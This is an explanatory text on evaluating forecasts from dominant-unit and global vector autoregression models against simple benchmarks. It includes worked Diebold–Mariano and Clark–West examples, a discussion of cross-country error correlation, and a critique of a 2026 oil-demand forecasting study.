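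Mexico shows how hard it is to separate the leader's effect from that of a star variable that consists mostly of the leader. In Mexico's inflation equation, the coefficient on foreign inflation is 11.30 and the coefficient on American inflation is −9.80, both statistically significant. If the United States made up 85% of Mexico's star variable, the total American effect would be 11.30 × 0.85 − 9.80 = −0.2, while at 90% it would be +0.4. The two coefficients mean little by themselves, but their combined effect on a forecast may still be reasonable as long as American and foreign inflation keep moving together.

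The United Kingdom's coefficient on American output, published as 0.76, is probably a copying error. The paper reports the same coefficient and t-ratio for American inflation, and the reported average of −0.16 for output is possible only if the British output coefficient is close to zero or negative.

The two models also differ in how shocks spread. In the model with American variables, an unexpected 0.5% fall in American output lowers British output by about 0.25% within a year and the British interest rate by 0.15 points within two years. Japan shows almost no significant response in this model, but its inflation and interest rate respond significantly in the long run in the model without American variables. The euro area responds similarly in both models.

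The largest difference is in the euro area's response to a fall in American interest rates, in the last row of the table. Two things limit what this shows. First, American inflation falls after the shock, and American output dips slightly before recovering. A rate cut by the central bank usually raises both, so the shock probably includes other bad news that lowers interest rates everywhere. Second, some of the gap between 0.12 and 0.02 may come from differences between the two euro area models other than the American variables. One model has a single domestic lag and two long-run relations, and the other has two lags and one relation.

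Chudik and Smith also favour the larger model because its confidence bands are narrower in 40 of 48 impulse responses. Its deviations from long-run relations fade faster too. About three-quarters of them shrink below 20% of their initial size within a year of a shock, compared with 28 of 49 in the smaller model. Neither result directly measures forecast accuracy.

Chudik and Smith report no out-of-sample forecasts. They show that the American variables contain information that the trade-weighted averages miss, but not that including them improves forecasts. If each extra coefficient raises RMSE by half a percent, the six in each equation raise it by about 3%, so the American variables must reduce it by more than that to be worth including. Forecasts from other GVARs cannot show whether they do unless they compare the same model with and without its dominant economy.

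### Software and later versions

Most forecasters don't have to program such a model themselves, because *GVAR Toolbox 2.0* (Smith and Galesi, 2014) provides free MATLAB code with an Excel interface. The previous version required every global variable, such as the oil price, to belong to one country's model, as in the model by Dees and colleagues. Version 2.0 added the option of a dominant unit with its own model. It also lets the user choose the lags for the weak exogeneity tests with an information criterion.

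In July 2016, Smith and Galesi corrected an error in the bootstrap impulse responses, which are used for confidence bands, in models with a dominant unit and feedback. Confidence bands from the original 2014 release may therefore be wrong for these models. A separate correction in May 2015 concerned conditional forecasts, which take the future path of some variables as known.

*Regional and Global Drivers of Iran's Inflation* (Hajamini and Seyyed Hosseini, 2021) uses oil and food prices as the dominant unit in a model of 34 countries from 1988Q4 to 2016Q4. The two prices have their own equations, which include feedback from weighted averages of all the countries' variables. Each country's model is small, with inflation, the exchange rate and the output gap (output relative to its trend) as domestic variables. The only foreign variables tested for weak exogeneity in each country are foreign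 inflation and the two prices. The test rejected weak exogeneity in 6 of 102 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Foreign shocks account for about 21% of the variation in Iran's inflation, including 8% from the inflation of its trading partners. With this design, the modeller does not have to decide which country leads, and each equation needs only a few more coefficients. But the design does not allow American output or interest rates to affect other countries more than their trade weights imply.

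Konstantakis and colleagues extended the design to two leaders, the United States and a 17-country euro area, whose variables enter the models of seven other economies. They also estimated all the equations jointly instead of one by one, using three-stage least squares, which takes account of the correlation between the equations' errors. Joint estimation is more efficient if every equation is right, but a mistake in one country's model can spread to the others. Chinese output responds significantly to an American output shock in the short run when the model has two leaders, but not when it has one.

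They also count the faster fading of shocks as an advantage of the model with two leaders. Its largest root, which determines how slowly a shock dies out, is 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the model with one leader. At those rates, 10% of a shock would remain after about 18 quarters with two leaders and about 28 with one. But faster fading is an advantage only if it matches how shocks fade in the actual economies. A model in which shocks fade too quickly will forecast a return to normal too early.

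None of these versions solves the problem of the extra coefficients. Chudik and Smith left it open and suggested combining their restrictions with Bayesian ones. The R package *BGVAR* estimates the country models with Bayesian methods before linking them through bilateral weights. With Bayesian shrinkage, a forecaster could keep equity prices and long-term interest rates in the model alongside the American variables.

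## Testing forecasts against an autoregression

An out-of-sample test of a dominant-unit model is easy to get wrong because information from the test years can enter the model, the data or the choice of results to report.

### Setting up a fair test

A forecaster can keep later information out by working in this order:

1. Fix the split between the estimation sample and the test sample.
2. Choose the dominant units, lag rules and filter thresholds on the estimation sample alone.
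3. For each forecast date, use the figures that statistical offices had published by then.
4. Re-estimate the equations as new data arrive, on an expanding or a rolling window.
5. Report the RMSE ratio for each country, variable and horizon.
6. Test whether the differences could be due to chance.

Pesaran and colleagues handled the first two steps by reusing a GVAR they had already fitted to the estimation sample. A forecaster can also choose the dominant units again during the test years, using only earlier data each time. Ditzen and colleagues select the dominant units and estimate the model only once, so their forecasts for 2024 use coefficients from data up to about 2006.

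The third step is the hardest. Statistical offices revise GDP for years, and Pesaran and colleagues used the data vintage (the figures available on a given date) from the end of 2006. Their forecast for 2004Q1 therefore starts from revised figures that nobody had in early 2004. For China and Saudi Arabia, they interpolated quarterly GDP from annual totals, so the Chinese figure for 2004Q1 depends on output in the rest of 2004, and the model then uses it to forecast 2004Q2. They also seasonally adjusted output in 16 of the 26 economies with a method that averages over both earlier and later quarters. The autoregression benefits from this later information too, though not necessarily as much as the GVAR does.

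*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) measures this effect for inflation models by running each model on real-time data and on revised data, then testing whether the two sets of errors differ. Publication delays can also bias a comparison. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) compares International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts with those from an AR(1) that uses last year's growth. The IMF did not have that figure when it made its forecast, so the comparison favours the AR(1).

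The benchmark should also be built as carefully as the model it is compared with. Pesaran and colleagues' main GVAR forecast averages 190 forecasts, from 19 models and ten estimation windows. Dovern, Feldkircher and Huber (2015), in *Does Joint Modelling of the World Economy Pay Off?*, point out that averaging might also have improved the simple benchmarks. Pesaran and colleagues did average the benchmarks across windows, with very similar results, but not across different autoregressive specifications.

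Pesaran and colleagues divide each four-quarter error by four, so their RMSEs are smaller at the longer horizon even though forecasting further ahead is harder. This scaling does not change the RMSE ratios.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether two sets of forecasts have the same expected loss, usually the squared error. For each test period, take the difference

dₜ = (autoregression's error)² − (rival's error)²

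A positive value means that the rival was more accurate. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

Here n is the number of test periods and V is the variance of dₜ. In a large sample, test statistics beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The table shows the test applied to the invented inflation forecasts from the first section, where the rival's RMSE was about 25% lower.

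| Quarter | AR(1), squared error | Rival, squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.250 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.160 | −0.030 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.090 | −0.012 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Mean | 0.302 | 0.165 | 0.137 |

The variance of the differences is 0.0295, so DM = 0.137/√(0.0295/4) = 1.60. In short samples this statistic is too large on average. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying it by

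√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and comparing the result with a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where h is the forecast horizon. With n = 4 and h = 1 the factor is 0.87, which gives 1.38. The 5% critical value is 3.18, so chance could easily explain the rival's 25% advantage. If the differences kept the same average and variance, the rival would need about 11 quarters to reach significance.

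Forecasts more than one period ahead need a further correction because their errors overlap. Suppose a shock in 2020Q2 lasts for a year. It affects the outcomes from 2020Q2 to 2021Q1, and the forecaster made all four year-ahead forecasts for those quarters before it happened. The four errors are largely one event. The variance therefore has to include the covariances between nearby differences:

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

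where γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. If h = 4 and the correlations are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, V is three times γ₀, and the statistic falls by a factor of 1.7.

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses this plain sum, which can be negative in a small sample and leave the statistic undefined. *Forecasting in the Fog* uses a Newey–West estimate, which avoids that problem by giving distant covariances less weight. With the usual weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, V in the example is 2.25 times γ₀, so the statistic is 15% larger than with the plain sum. The R package *ForeComp* (2026) offers several variance estimates with matching critical values, so a forecaster can check whether a result holds under different methods.

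No correction can make up for the small amount of data in Ditzen and colleagues' test, which uses about 18 years to evaluate forecasts up to eight years ahead. At the eight-year horizon, the short-sample correction factor is 0.58, and the test period contains only two complete eight-year spans that do not overlap.

### When the larger model contains the autoregression

The autoregression is nested in the direct equation, because the two are the same when the true coefficient on the dominant unit, β, is zero. Even then, the direct equation has to estimate β, and the estimation error adds noise to its forecasts. Its expected squared error is therefore higher than the autoregression's, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic tends to be negative instead of centring on zero.

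The size of the penalty follows from a little algebra. When β is zero, the larger model's error equals the autoregression's error plus the gap between the two forecasts. The gap is pure noise, unrelated to the error, so on average it raises the squared error by the square of the gap. The Clark–West test, published in 2007, adds this amount back:

fₜ = (autoregression's error)² − (rival's error)² + (gap between the forecasts)²

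The forecaster then runs a one-sided test of whether the average of fₜ is above zero. In the invented example, the gaps are 0.30, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.20. Adding their squares raises the average from 0.137 to 0.170 and the statistic from 1.38 to 1.41, which is still not significant.

The Clark–West test checks whether the dominant unit has any predictive content, while the Diebold–Mariano test checks whether including it makes forecasts more accurate once estimation error is counted. With 100 quarters of data, estimating one extra coefficient raises the error variance by about 1%. A dominant unit that would lower the variance by 0.5% if β were known has predictive content, and Clark–West would detect it in a long enough test sample, but the autoregression would still forecast slightly better. The RMSE ratio is therefore more useful for choosing a forecasting model, and Clark–West is more useful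 for judging whether foreign news matters.

Ditzen and colleagues use the Diebold–Mariano test to compare their dominant-unit models with the autoregression. The test is biased against the larger model when one model nests the other, so nesting cannot explain the cases in which the dominant-unit models forecast better than the autoregression.

### Comparing several models at once

Ditzen and colleagues compare an autoregression with four rivals, which makes ten possible pairs. A forecaster who tests every pair will sometimes find a winner by chance. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, instead gives a group of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The procedure first tests whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the forecaster drops the model with the worst relative performance and tests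 the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. Critical values come from resampling blocks of the test period, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring errors.

Suppose the first test rejects equal accuracy among five models and removes the autoregression with added domestic variables. The second removes the plain autoregression, and the third finds no significant difference among the remaining three models. The forecaster can say that dominant units beat the autoregression but not which version is best. With only eight quarters, the first test might fail to reject, leaving all five models in the set. Membership of a large set is therefore weak evidence in a model's favour. Ditzen and colleagues report the share of countries in which each model survives, which is informative only alongside the number of models that survive with it.

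### Pooling countries

To test errors pooled across countries, Pesaran and colleagues developed a panel version of the Diebold–Mariano test. Let zᵢₜ be the GVAR's squared error minus the benchmark's for country i in quarter t. Negative values favour the GVAR, the reverse of the sign above. With m countries and n quarters, the statistic is

DM = z̄ / √[(1/mn) × s̄²]

where z̄ is the average of all the mn differences and s̄² is the average across countries of each country's variance over time. For 26 economies, this gives 208 differences instead of eight. In the comparison of output growth with an AR(1), the statistic is −2.515, beyond the one-sided 5% critical value of −1.645.

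This formula assumes that the differences are independent across countries as well as over time. If a global shock makes one model look good or bad everywhere at once, they are not. When every pair of countries has a correlation of ρ, the true variance of the average is larger than the formula's by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 26 countries and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 25 × 0.3 = 8.5. The standard error should then be √8.5 = 2.9 times larger, and the statistic should be about −0.86 instead of −2.515. A correlation of only 0.06 would make it insignificant. Adding countries hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.3 the 208 differences carry as much information as about 24 independent ones, and no number of countries would raise that above 27.

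Correlated forecast errors do not always produce correlated differences, since a shock that both models miss can partly cancel. But dominant-unit models are especially exposed. The difference in squared errors can be rewritten as

dᵢₜ = (rival's forecast − autoregression's forecast) × (sum of the two errors)

A dominant-unit model's forecasts differ from the autoregression's mostly because of the same American or oil-price figure in every country. After a strong American quarter, its forecasts are higher than the autoregression's wherever β, the coefficient on the American figure, is positive. If a world recession follows, outcomes fall below both forecasts everywhere, and the model is less accurate than the autoregression in all those countries at once.

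### Tests that allow for shared shocks

The simplest remedy is to average the differences across countries in each quarter and run an ordinary Diebold–Mariano test on the averages. The variance of the averages then reflects any correlation between countries. Qu and colleagues prove that this test is valid under any form of dependence between countries, as long as the dependence over time is weak. The drawback is that averaging reduces Pesaran and colleagues' 208 differences to eight observations.

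Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, arrive at a similar test and suggest first checking whether the differences are correlated across countries and over time. They compared OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. They clearly rejected independence and, using a statistical criterion, found six common factors in the differences. The first factor dropped sharply in 2008 and peaked in 2010, so the financial crisis affected the two organisations' relative accuracy in many countries at once.

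Tests that ignore dependence between countries can reject equal forecast accuracy far too often. In simulations by Qu and colleagues in which the two sets of forecasts were equally accurate, a test that assumed independence between countries rejected equality 45–80% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A test that allowed for the dependence came close to 5%. However, with 50 periods and forecast errors that persisted over time, even that test rejected equality about 10% of the time, and about 25% when the persistence was strong.

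For short samples, Qu and colleagues propose dividing the test period into blocks, averaging the differences over all countries within each block, and applying a t-test to the block averages. The blocks must be roughly independent, but the test doesn't require estimating the covariances over time. Its false rejection rate was close to 5% in nearly all their simulations.

They also propose a randomisation test, which flips the signs of the block averages in every possible combination and counts how often this makes their sum larger in absolute value. With three blocks, the p-value is zero whenever all three averages have the same sign, which happens by chance a quarter of the time. A forecaster needs at least six blocks to keep the chance of a false rejection below 5%. Qu and colleagues used three blocks, before, during and after the financial crisis, to compare the IMF's growth forecasts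 with the AR(1). They obtained p-values below 0.01 and called this very strong evidence, but the test with each year as its own block did not reject equal accuracy.

### How summaries mislead

A panel of 33 countries, several variables and four horizons produces hundreds of ratios, so every study summarises them. The result can depend on which average is used, for example if a model did slightly worse than the autoregression in three stable countries and much better in one with high inflation.

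| Country | AR(1) RMSE | Model RMSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| D, high inflation | 6.00 | 4.20 | 0.70 |

The mean of the four ratios is 1.00, the median is 1.10, and the ratio of the mean RMSEs is 0.78. The last figure depends almost entirely on country D. Pesaran and colleagues average RMSEs across countries. For one-quarter inflation forecasts, the ratio of their average to the AR(1)'s is 0.73 for all 26 economies but 0.87 without the five Latin American ones. A mean of ratios can make each model look worse than the other. If the ratios are 0.5 and 2, their mean is 1.25 whichever model is in the denominator, while their geometric mean is 1.

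Ditzen and colleagues report the share of countries in which a model beats the benchmark, but this share does not measure how large the gains and losses are. A model that is 1% better in 27 countries and 30% worse in three beats the benchmark in 90% of them. Shared shocks also make a high share more likely to occur by chance. If a model and the benchmark were equally good in 33 independent countries, the model would win in 23 or more of them about 2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between countries, it would do so about one time in five.

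Gains can also come from a single episode. In the four-quarter example, the first quarter supplies 71% of the rival's total gain. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes that large gains increase the variance in the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, just as large losses do. If a model ties with the autoregression in every quarter but one, the statistic is 1 however large the gain in that quarter, while a larger gain can lower the RMSE ratio further. Four equal gains and 36 ties in 40 quarters give a statistic of 2.1 if the forecaster treats the quarters as independent, even if all four gains belong to one crisis. A plot of the cumulative difference over time shows such episodes.

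The choice of test period matters for dominant-unit models because Dovern and colleagues, for a GVAR, and Ditzen and colleagues, for oil demand, find the largest gains in volatile periods. A test on calm years such as 2004–2005 may understate what these models can do, and one that includes 2008 and 2020 may overstate what they do in a normal year. However, Akgun and colleagues compared the IMF's inflation forecasts with a random walk in 127 countries and found the clearest difference before the financial crisis.

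Finally, a forecaster can tune the settings after seeing the results. When Akgun and colleagues split their 29 countries into the G7 and the rest, they found no significant difference in accuracy between OECD and IMF forecasts. They then let an algorithm sort the countries into two groups by the differences in accuracy, and every test rejected equal accuracy. That result was almost guaranteed, because even if the countries' average differences were pure noise, sorting them into high and low values would produce one group averaging about 0.8 standard deviations above zero and another averaging about 0.8 below.

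The same applies to the choice among models. In Pesaran and colleagues' one-quarter forecasts of output, about a third of the individual GVAR forecasts were more accurate than the average of all 190, but the best ones differed from country to country, and nobody could have identified them beforehand. Pesaran and colleagues describe the ideal as three separate samples, one for building the model, one for comparing settings and one for a single final test. Quarterly inflation data since 1979 are barely long enough for this. Sixty years of annual oil data are too short, so the forecaster has to fix the settings in advance or report the results for all of them.

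## Forecasting oil demand from a few dominant economies

The 2022 inflation study by Ditzen and Ravazzolo set out to identify dominant units. In February 2026, Ditzen and colleagues took the next step and used such units to forecast oil demand, with a separate equation for each country and horizon:

gᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ = aᵢₕ + ρᵢₕ(L)gᵢₜ + βᵢₕ(L)dₜ + uᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ

Here gᵢₜ is the growth of country i's oil consumption in year t, measured as a change in logs, and dₜ is the list of the dominant units' latest growth rates. (L) means that the equation can also include earlier years, with the number selected by the BIC. Each country's equation uses the same dominant units but has its own coefficients.

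For the OECD, LASSO selected South Korea, the United States and Austria as the dominant units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italy's equation has a constant of −0.5, a coefficient of 0.1 on Italian growth, and coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1 on growth in the three units. If oil demand changed last year by −1% in Italy, 2% in South Korea, 1% in the United States and 0.5% in Austria, the forecast for Italy is −0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.05%.

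The larger of the two samples is called the GVAR sample because it uses the 33 countries of the GVAR database. Ditzen and colleagues do not estimate a GVAR, since their equations contain no star variables and there is no world model to solve.

The selection step uses only same-year links, which may not help a forecast. Ditzen and colleagues considered searching for lagged links but thought this would make the estimates too unstable with so few years of data.

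### Data, split and rivals

The data are annual and run from 1965 to 2024, which gives 59 growth rates. The 70/30 split between estimation and test years falls at 2007, leaving 17 or 18 test years, depending on whether 2007 is one of them.

The dominant-unit models compete with three others:

- an autoregression, which is the benchmark
- the same autoregression with four fundamentals forced in: population, GDP, energy intensity and the price of West Texas Intermediate crude oil
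- a rigorous LASSO that picks predictors separately for each country

The forecast at horizon h is for growth in a single year, not total growth up to that year. A planner who wants the level of Italian oil demand in eight years has to add up eight forecasts, and the published errors do not measure the accuracy of that sum. The single-year target also explains why the autoregression's average RMSE for OECD countries falls slightly with the horizon, from 6.9 percentage points one year ahead to 6.5 points eight years ahead. Last year's growth is apparently so little help in predicting next year's that the autoregression is no more accurate with recent data than with old data.

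### The headline and the appendix

The main result of Ditzen and colleagues is that, one year ahead, the model with LASSO-selected units forecasts better than the autoregression in every OECD country by the Diebold–Mariano test, and significantly better in 97% of them. The share of countries with a significant improvement falls to 93% two years ahead, 77% four years ahead and 63% eight years ahead. In the 33-country sample, it is 91% one year ahead.

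The appendix gives the size of the errors, and the picture is quite different. The table shows one-year forecasts for the OECD.

| Model | Significantly better than the autoregression | RMSE ratio | In the model confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | – | 100% | 93% of countries |
| Autoregression with fundamentals | 63% of countries | 126% | 73% |
| LASSO for each country | 87% | 107% | 67% |
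| Dominant units, LASSO | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Dominant units, OCMT | 83% | 101% | 87% |

The best dominant-unit model lowers the average error by about 3%, from 6.9 to 6.7 percentage points, a small gain for a result reported as significant in nearly every country. The other results are harder to believe. Forcing the model to include the fundamentals raises the RMSE by a quarter, yet this version is reported to be significantly more accurate than the autoregression in 63% of countries.

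The last column also conflicts with the first. The shares are all multiples of one thirtieth, so they must come from 30 countries, although the table's label refers to 34 and the appendix lists 32. Out of 30 countries, the autoregression loses significantly in 29 and remains among the possible best models in 28, so at least 27 countries must be in both groups. Some overlap is normal, because the confidence set compares seven models at once and rejects a model only on strong evidence. For example, it keeps the model with the fundamentals in 73% of countries. But an overlap of 27 countries out of 30 is hard to explain if both tests used the same forecasts.

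The gain in RMSE disappears at longer horizons. The next table gives the ratios for all the models, in percent. The unfiltered rows come from a selection without the filter on diagonal entries.

| Model | OECD, 1 year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 33 countries, 1 year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with fundamentals | 126 | 112 | 113 | 113 | 127 | 118 | 262 | 115 |
| LASSO for each country | 107 | 115 | 104 | 104 | 114 | 117 | 141 | 128 |
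| Dominant units, LASSO | 97 | 101 | 100 | 104 | 97 | 96 | 99 | 103 |
| Dominant units, OCMT | 101 | 105 | 102 | 104 | 98 | 99 | 101 | 102 |
| Dominant units, LASSO, unfiltered | 94 | 97 | 97 | 101 | 96 | 95 | 100 | 102 |
| Dominant units, OCMT, unfiltered | 97 | 98 | 96 | 102 | 92 | 94 | 98 | 101 |

The results are somewhat better in the 33-country sample, where using the LASSO-selected units lowers the RMSE at one, two and four years. One year ahead, the confidence set includes the autoregression in 64% of those countries and the model with LASSO-selected units in 88%.

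Eight years ahead, every model in the table is less accurate than the autoregression in both samples. This is hard to reconcile with the Diebold–Mariano statistics, which favour the LASSO-selected units in 80% of OECD countries at that horizon. A few large losses could outweigh many small gains and produce an average ratio of 104%. But if 24 countries had ratios of 95%, the other six would need to average 140%, and the autoregression should then drop out of many confidence sets, whereas it remains in 97% of them.

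These figures are averages of the countries' own ratios, so a few countries with very poor forecasts probably inflate the 262% in the first row. The average RMSE of that model is only 63% above the autoregression's.

### Why the two sets of results disagree

Ditzen and colleagues do not discuss the conflict. The most likely cause, though this is an inference, is that the Diebold–Mariano statistics include the training years. Their plots of the statistic over time cover both the training and forecast periods, separated by a vertical line at 2007. If the counts of countries also use both periods, the models were fitted to about 41 of the roughly 58 years in each count.

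A larger model nearly always fits its training data better than a smaller model it contains, even if the extra predictors are useless. A Diebold–Mariano test run on the training data would therefore tend to favor the larger model. This would explain how the model with fundamentals can be "significantly better" in 63% of countries and 26% worse on RMSE. The RMSE ratios must come mainly from the test years, since least squares with four extra predictors could hardly fit the training data so much worse.

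A rough calculation suggests that 17 test years are too few to detect a 3% reduction in RMSE. Suppose a model's RMSE is 97% of the autoregression's, and its errors are unrelated to the gap between the two forecasts. The yearly difference in squared errors then has a standard deviation about eight times its mean, so the expected test statistic over 17 years is about 0.5. It would take about 270 test years for the expected statistic to reach 1.96.

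The training years may not be the whole explanation. With three extra coefficients, the same kind of calculation gives an expected statistic of roughly 1.4 over the full period, which would make a minority of countries significant, not 97%. Equations with more lags would fit the training years more closely and produce larger statistics. The variance estimate might also be too small. Recomputing the test on the years after 2007 alone would settle most of this, and it needs only the existing forecast errors.

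Until somebody does that, the RMSE ratios deserve more weight than the counts of countries because the ratios, unlike the counts, match what theory predicts for models with extra coefficients.

### Gains in volatile years

Ditzen and colleagues report that dominant units improve forecasts most when oil demand is volatile. Their yearly statistics peak around the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the recent conflicts. The researchers suggest that dominant economies give a cleaner signal of a global shock than each country's own noisy data.

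Each of those statistics compares two models across all the countries in a single year, so shared shocks can inflate it. With 30 countries and a correlation of 0.3 between them, a statistic of 2.7 should be about 0.9. This correlation is likely to be high in a crisis, and nobody can estimate it from one year of data.

Timing raises another doubt, because a one-year forecast for 2020 uses data only up to 2019, when South Korean and American oil demand showed no sign of the pandemic. If the dominant-unit model did better in 2020, it was probably because its forecast happened to be lower. A real advantage should appear in the forecast for 2021, which can use the dominant economies' 2020 figures. The model is more likely to have had a real advantage during the financial crisis, which took more than a year to spread.

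The mean absolute error (MAE) gives less weight to large misses than the RMSE does, so if the gains came mostly from crisis years, the RMSE ratio should be lower than the MAE ratio. One year ahead, it is higher. The LASSO-selected units lower the MAE by 3.9% for the OECD and 4.9% for the 33 countries, but the RMSE by only 2.8% in both. Four and eight years ahead in the OECD, the RMSE ratio is lower than the MAE ratio, though at eight years both are above 100%. These tables therefore show little sign that the one-year gains depend on crises.

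The RMSE ratios could still depend heavily on the pandemic. If the errors were 4 percentage points in 15 test years and 15 points in two pandemic years, the RMSE would be 6.4, close to the published averages, and those two years would account for 65% of the total squared error.

### Fewer predictors, lower errors

The filters in the selection step were meant to exclude countries that only look dominant. The unfiltered selection has the lower RMSE ratio in 29 of the 32 comparisons in the appendix, which cover both samples, both selection methods, four horizons, and models with and without common factors. However, Ditzen and colleagues conclude from the Diebold–Mariano statistics that relaxing the filter "does not improve forecast performance".

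The unfiltered selections may do better simply because they are smaller. Three of the four contain a single Japanese or South Korean series, while the filtered selections contain two or three units. With about 40 years of training data, each unnecessary coefficient raises the RMSE by about 1.25%, so going from three predictors to one should lower it by 2.5%. For LASSO in the OECD, the actual reduction is 3.0 points one year ahead and about the same at the other horizons.

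LASSO for the 33 countries is the only unfiltered selection that still has three units, and it gains the least. One year ahead, its ratio is 1.5 points lower than the filtered version's, but four years ahead it is higher. The same arithmetic fits the eight-year results. Only about 33 pairs of observations remain at that horizon, so three useless predictors would raise the RMSE by around 4.5%. The published losses for the OECD, 4.1% with LASSO and 4.4% with OCMT, are what a forecaster should expect if the dominant units contain no information about growth eight years ahead.

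With 40 annual observations, a forecaster can reasonably use one or two foreign series but needs a strong reason to add a third. It would be a mistake to go further and conclude that Japan or South Korea alone is the right predictor, because that choice would be based on results from the test years.

### What a forecaster can use

The clearest finding is that using the same predictors for every country gives better forecasts than choosing them separately for each. The country-by-country LASSO has a higher RMSE than the LASSO-selected dominant units at every horizon in both samples, except for a near tie at eight years in the OECD. With 40 observations and many candidates, a separate search in each country picks up a lot of noise. In the 33-country sample, the advantage shrinks once the models allow for common factors. One year ahead, the separate LASSO's RMSE ratio drops from 114% to 106%,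 while the dominant units' ratio rises from 97% to 99%.

Forcing fundamentals into the model produces worse forecasts than leaving them out, according to the RMSE ratios and the paper's text, but the counts of countries do not support this. Eight years ahead in the 33-country sample, the model with fundamentals is significantly better than the autoregression in 64% of countries, compared with 39% for the model with LASSO-selected units.

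The gain over the plain autoregression is about 3% one year ahead, with no reliable gain after that for OECD countries. An average error of 6.7 percentage points is still large compared with recent growth in oil demand. In 2025, demand grew by 0.4% in the OECD and 1.3% worldwide, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the latest edition of the study's data source. Much of the error probably comes from small countries, since the averages give Luxembourg and Iceland the same weight as the United States.

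Ditzen and colleagues also forecast total demand for each sample, which avoids that problem because national shocks partly cancel. Forecasts using the LASSO-selected units significantly beat the autoregression at all horizons for the OECD and at one to four years for the 33 countries. For the OECD, forecasts using the OCMT-selected units do so only at one and eight years, which is odd because accuracy should fall as the horizon lengthens. The appendix tables give RMSEs for the countries but not for the totals, so the evidence on totals rests on the test that looks doubtful elsewhere.

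None of the rival models includes a broad measure of world activity apart from the oil price. Yet Baumeister, Korobilis and Lee (2020), in *Energy Markets and Global Economic Conditions*, found world industrial production to be one of the most useful indicators for forecasting real oil prices and global petroleum consumption. The 3% gain may therefore arise because South Korean or American oil demand tracks the state of the world economy.

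A forecaster working in real time would also face a delay. The national figures for 2025 appeared in an edition that covers the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in late February 2026, so nobody could have used them to forecast 2026 before the year began.

That closure provides a new test of the claim about volatile periods. In February, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected world oil demand to rise by 850,000 barrels a day in 2026 (Shafaq News, *Global oil demand to rise 850 kb/d in 2026*, 2026). By November it expected a fall of 2.7 million barrels a day, to 102.3 million (崔, *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, Xinhua, 2026). Neither the dominant-unit model nor the autoregression could have predicted this from 2025 data.

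The forecast for 2027 will be more informative, because the model can then use 2026 data from the dominant economies. It will also be difficult, because the IEA expects demand to recover by 2 million barrels a day, while any equation with positive coefficients will turn a bad 2026 into a lower forecast for 2027. Annual data also hide the turning point by reducing 2026 to a single negative growth rate. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) gives the IEA's year-on-year declines as 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter, 3.8 million in the third and an expected 2.7 million in the fourth, so demand was already recovering by the autumn.

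The economics index IDEAS currently lists the paper by Ditzen and colleagues only as a working paper, with no revision, journal version or citations. A corrected version of the test may still appear.

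## How global vector autoregressions have fared against simple benchmarks

Most of the evidence on forecasting with foreign data comes from global vector autoregressions (GVARs) rather than from separate equations for each country, which the oil study used. Researchers have compared GVARs with simple benchmarks since 2008. GVARs have beaten an autoregression mainly when the forecaster averaged many versions of the model or shrank its coefficients.

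### The test on 2004 and 2005

Pesaran and colleagues compared their GVAR with four benchmarks: an AR(1), an AR(1) with a trend, a random walk and a random walk with drift. Their main forecast is an average over 19 models and ten estimation windows. The table shows the ratio of its one-quarter RMSE to that of the AR(1), and to that of whichever benchmark turned out most accurate for each variable.

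| Variable | Without Latin America: against AR(1) | Against best benchmark | All economies: against AR(1) | Against best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inflation | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| Short-term interest rate | 0.89 | 1.27 | 0.56 | 3.72 |
| Long-term interest rate | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Real equity prices | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
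| Real exchange rate | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

The GVAR forecast output better than every benchmark. Its lead was largest in a group of ten industrialised economies plus China, where its errors were 10% lower than the best benchmark's for output and 9% lower for inflation. It clearly beat the AR(1) for equity prices but only tied with the random walk with drift. The random walk did better for interest rates and exchange rates.

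Pesaran and colleagues point out that the best benchmark is a demanding standard, because different simple models are best for different variables and forecasters can't know beforehand which ones. But a random walk, with or without drift, was best or joint best in all but one of the comparisons in the table. A forecaster who always used the version with drift would have come within about 2% of the best benchmark, except on short-term interest rates.

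The panel Diebold–Mariano statistics are mostly consistent with the ratios. For output in all economies, the statistic against the random walk with drift is −1.701, just past the critical value of −1.645, in a test that treats countries as independent. For inflation, the statistic against the plain random walk is 3.455, which clearly favours the random walk.

Across all economies at a four-quarter horizon, the GVAR beat the AR(1) for all six variables, with forecast errors 0.34 to 0.91 times as large. It did not beat the best benchmark for any of them. Compared with that benchmark, it tied for output and exchange rates, but its error was 10% higher for equity prices and 37% higher for inflation.

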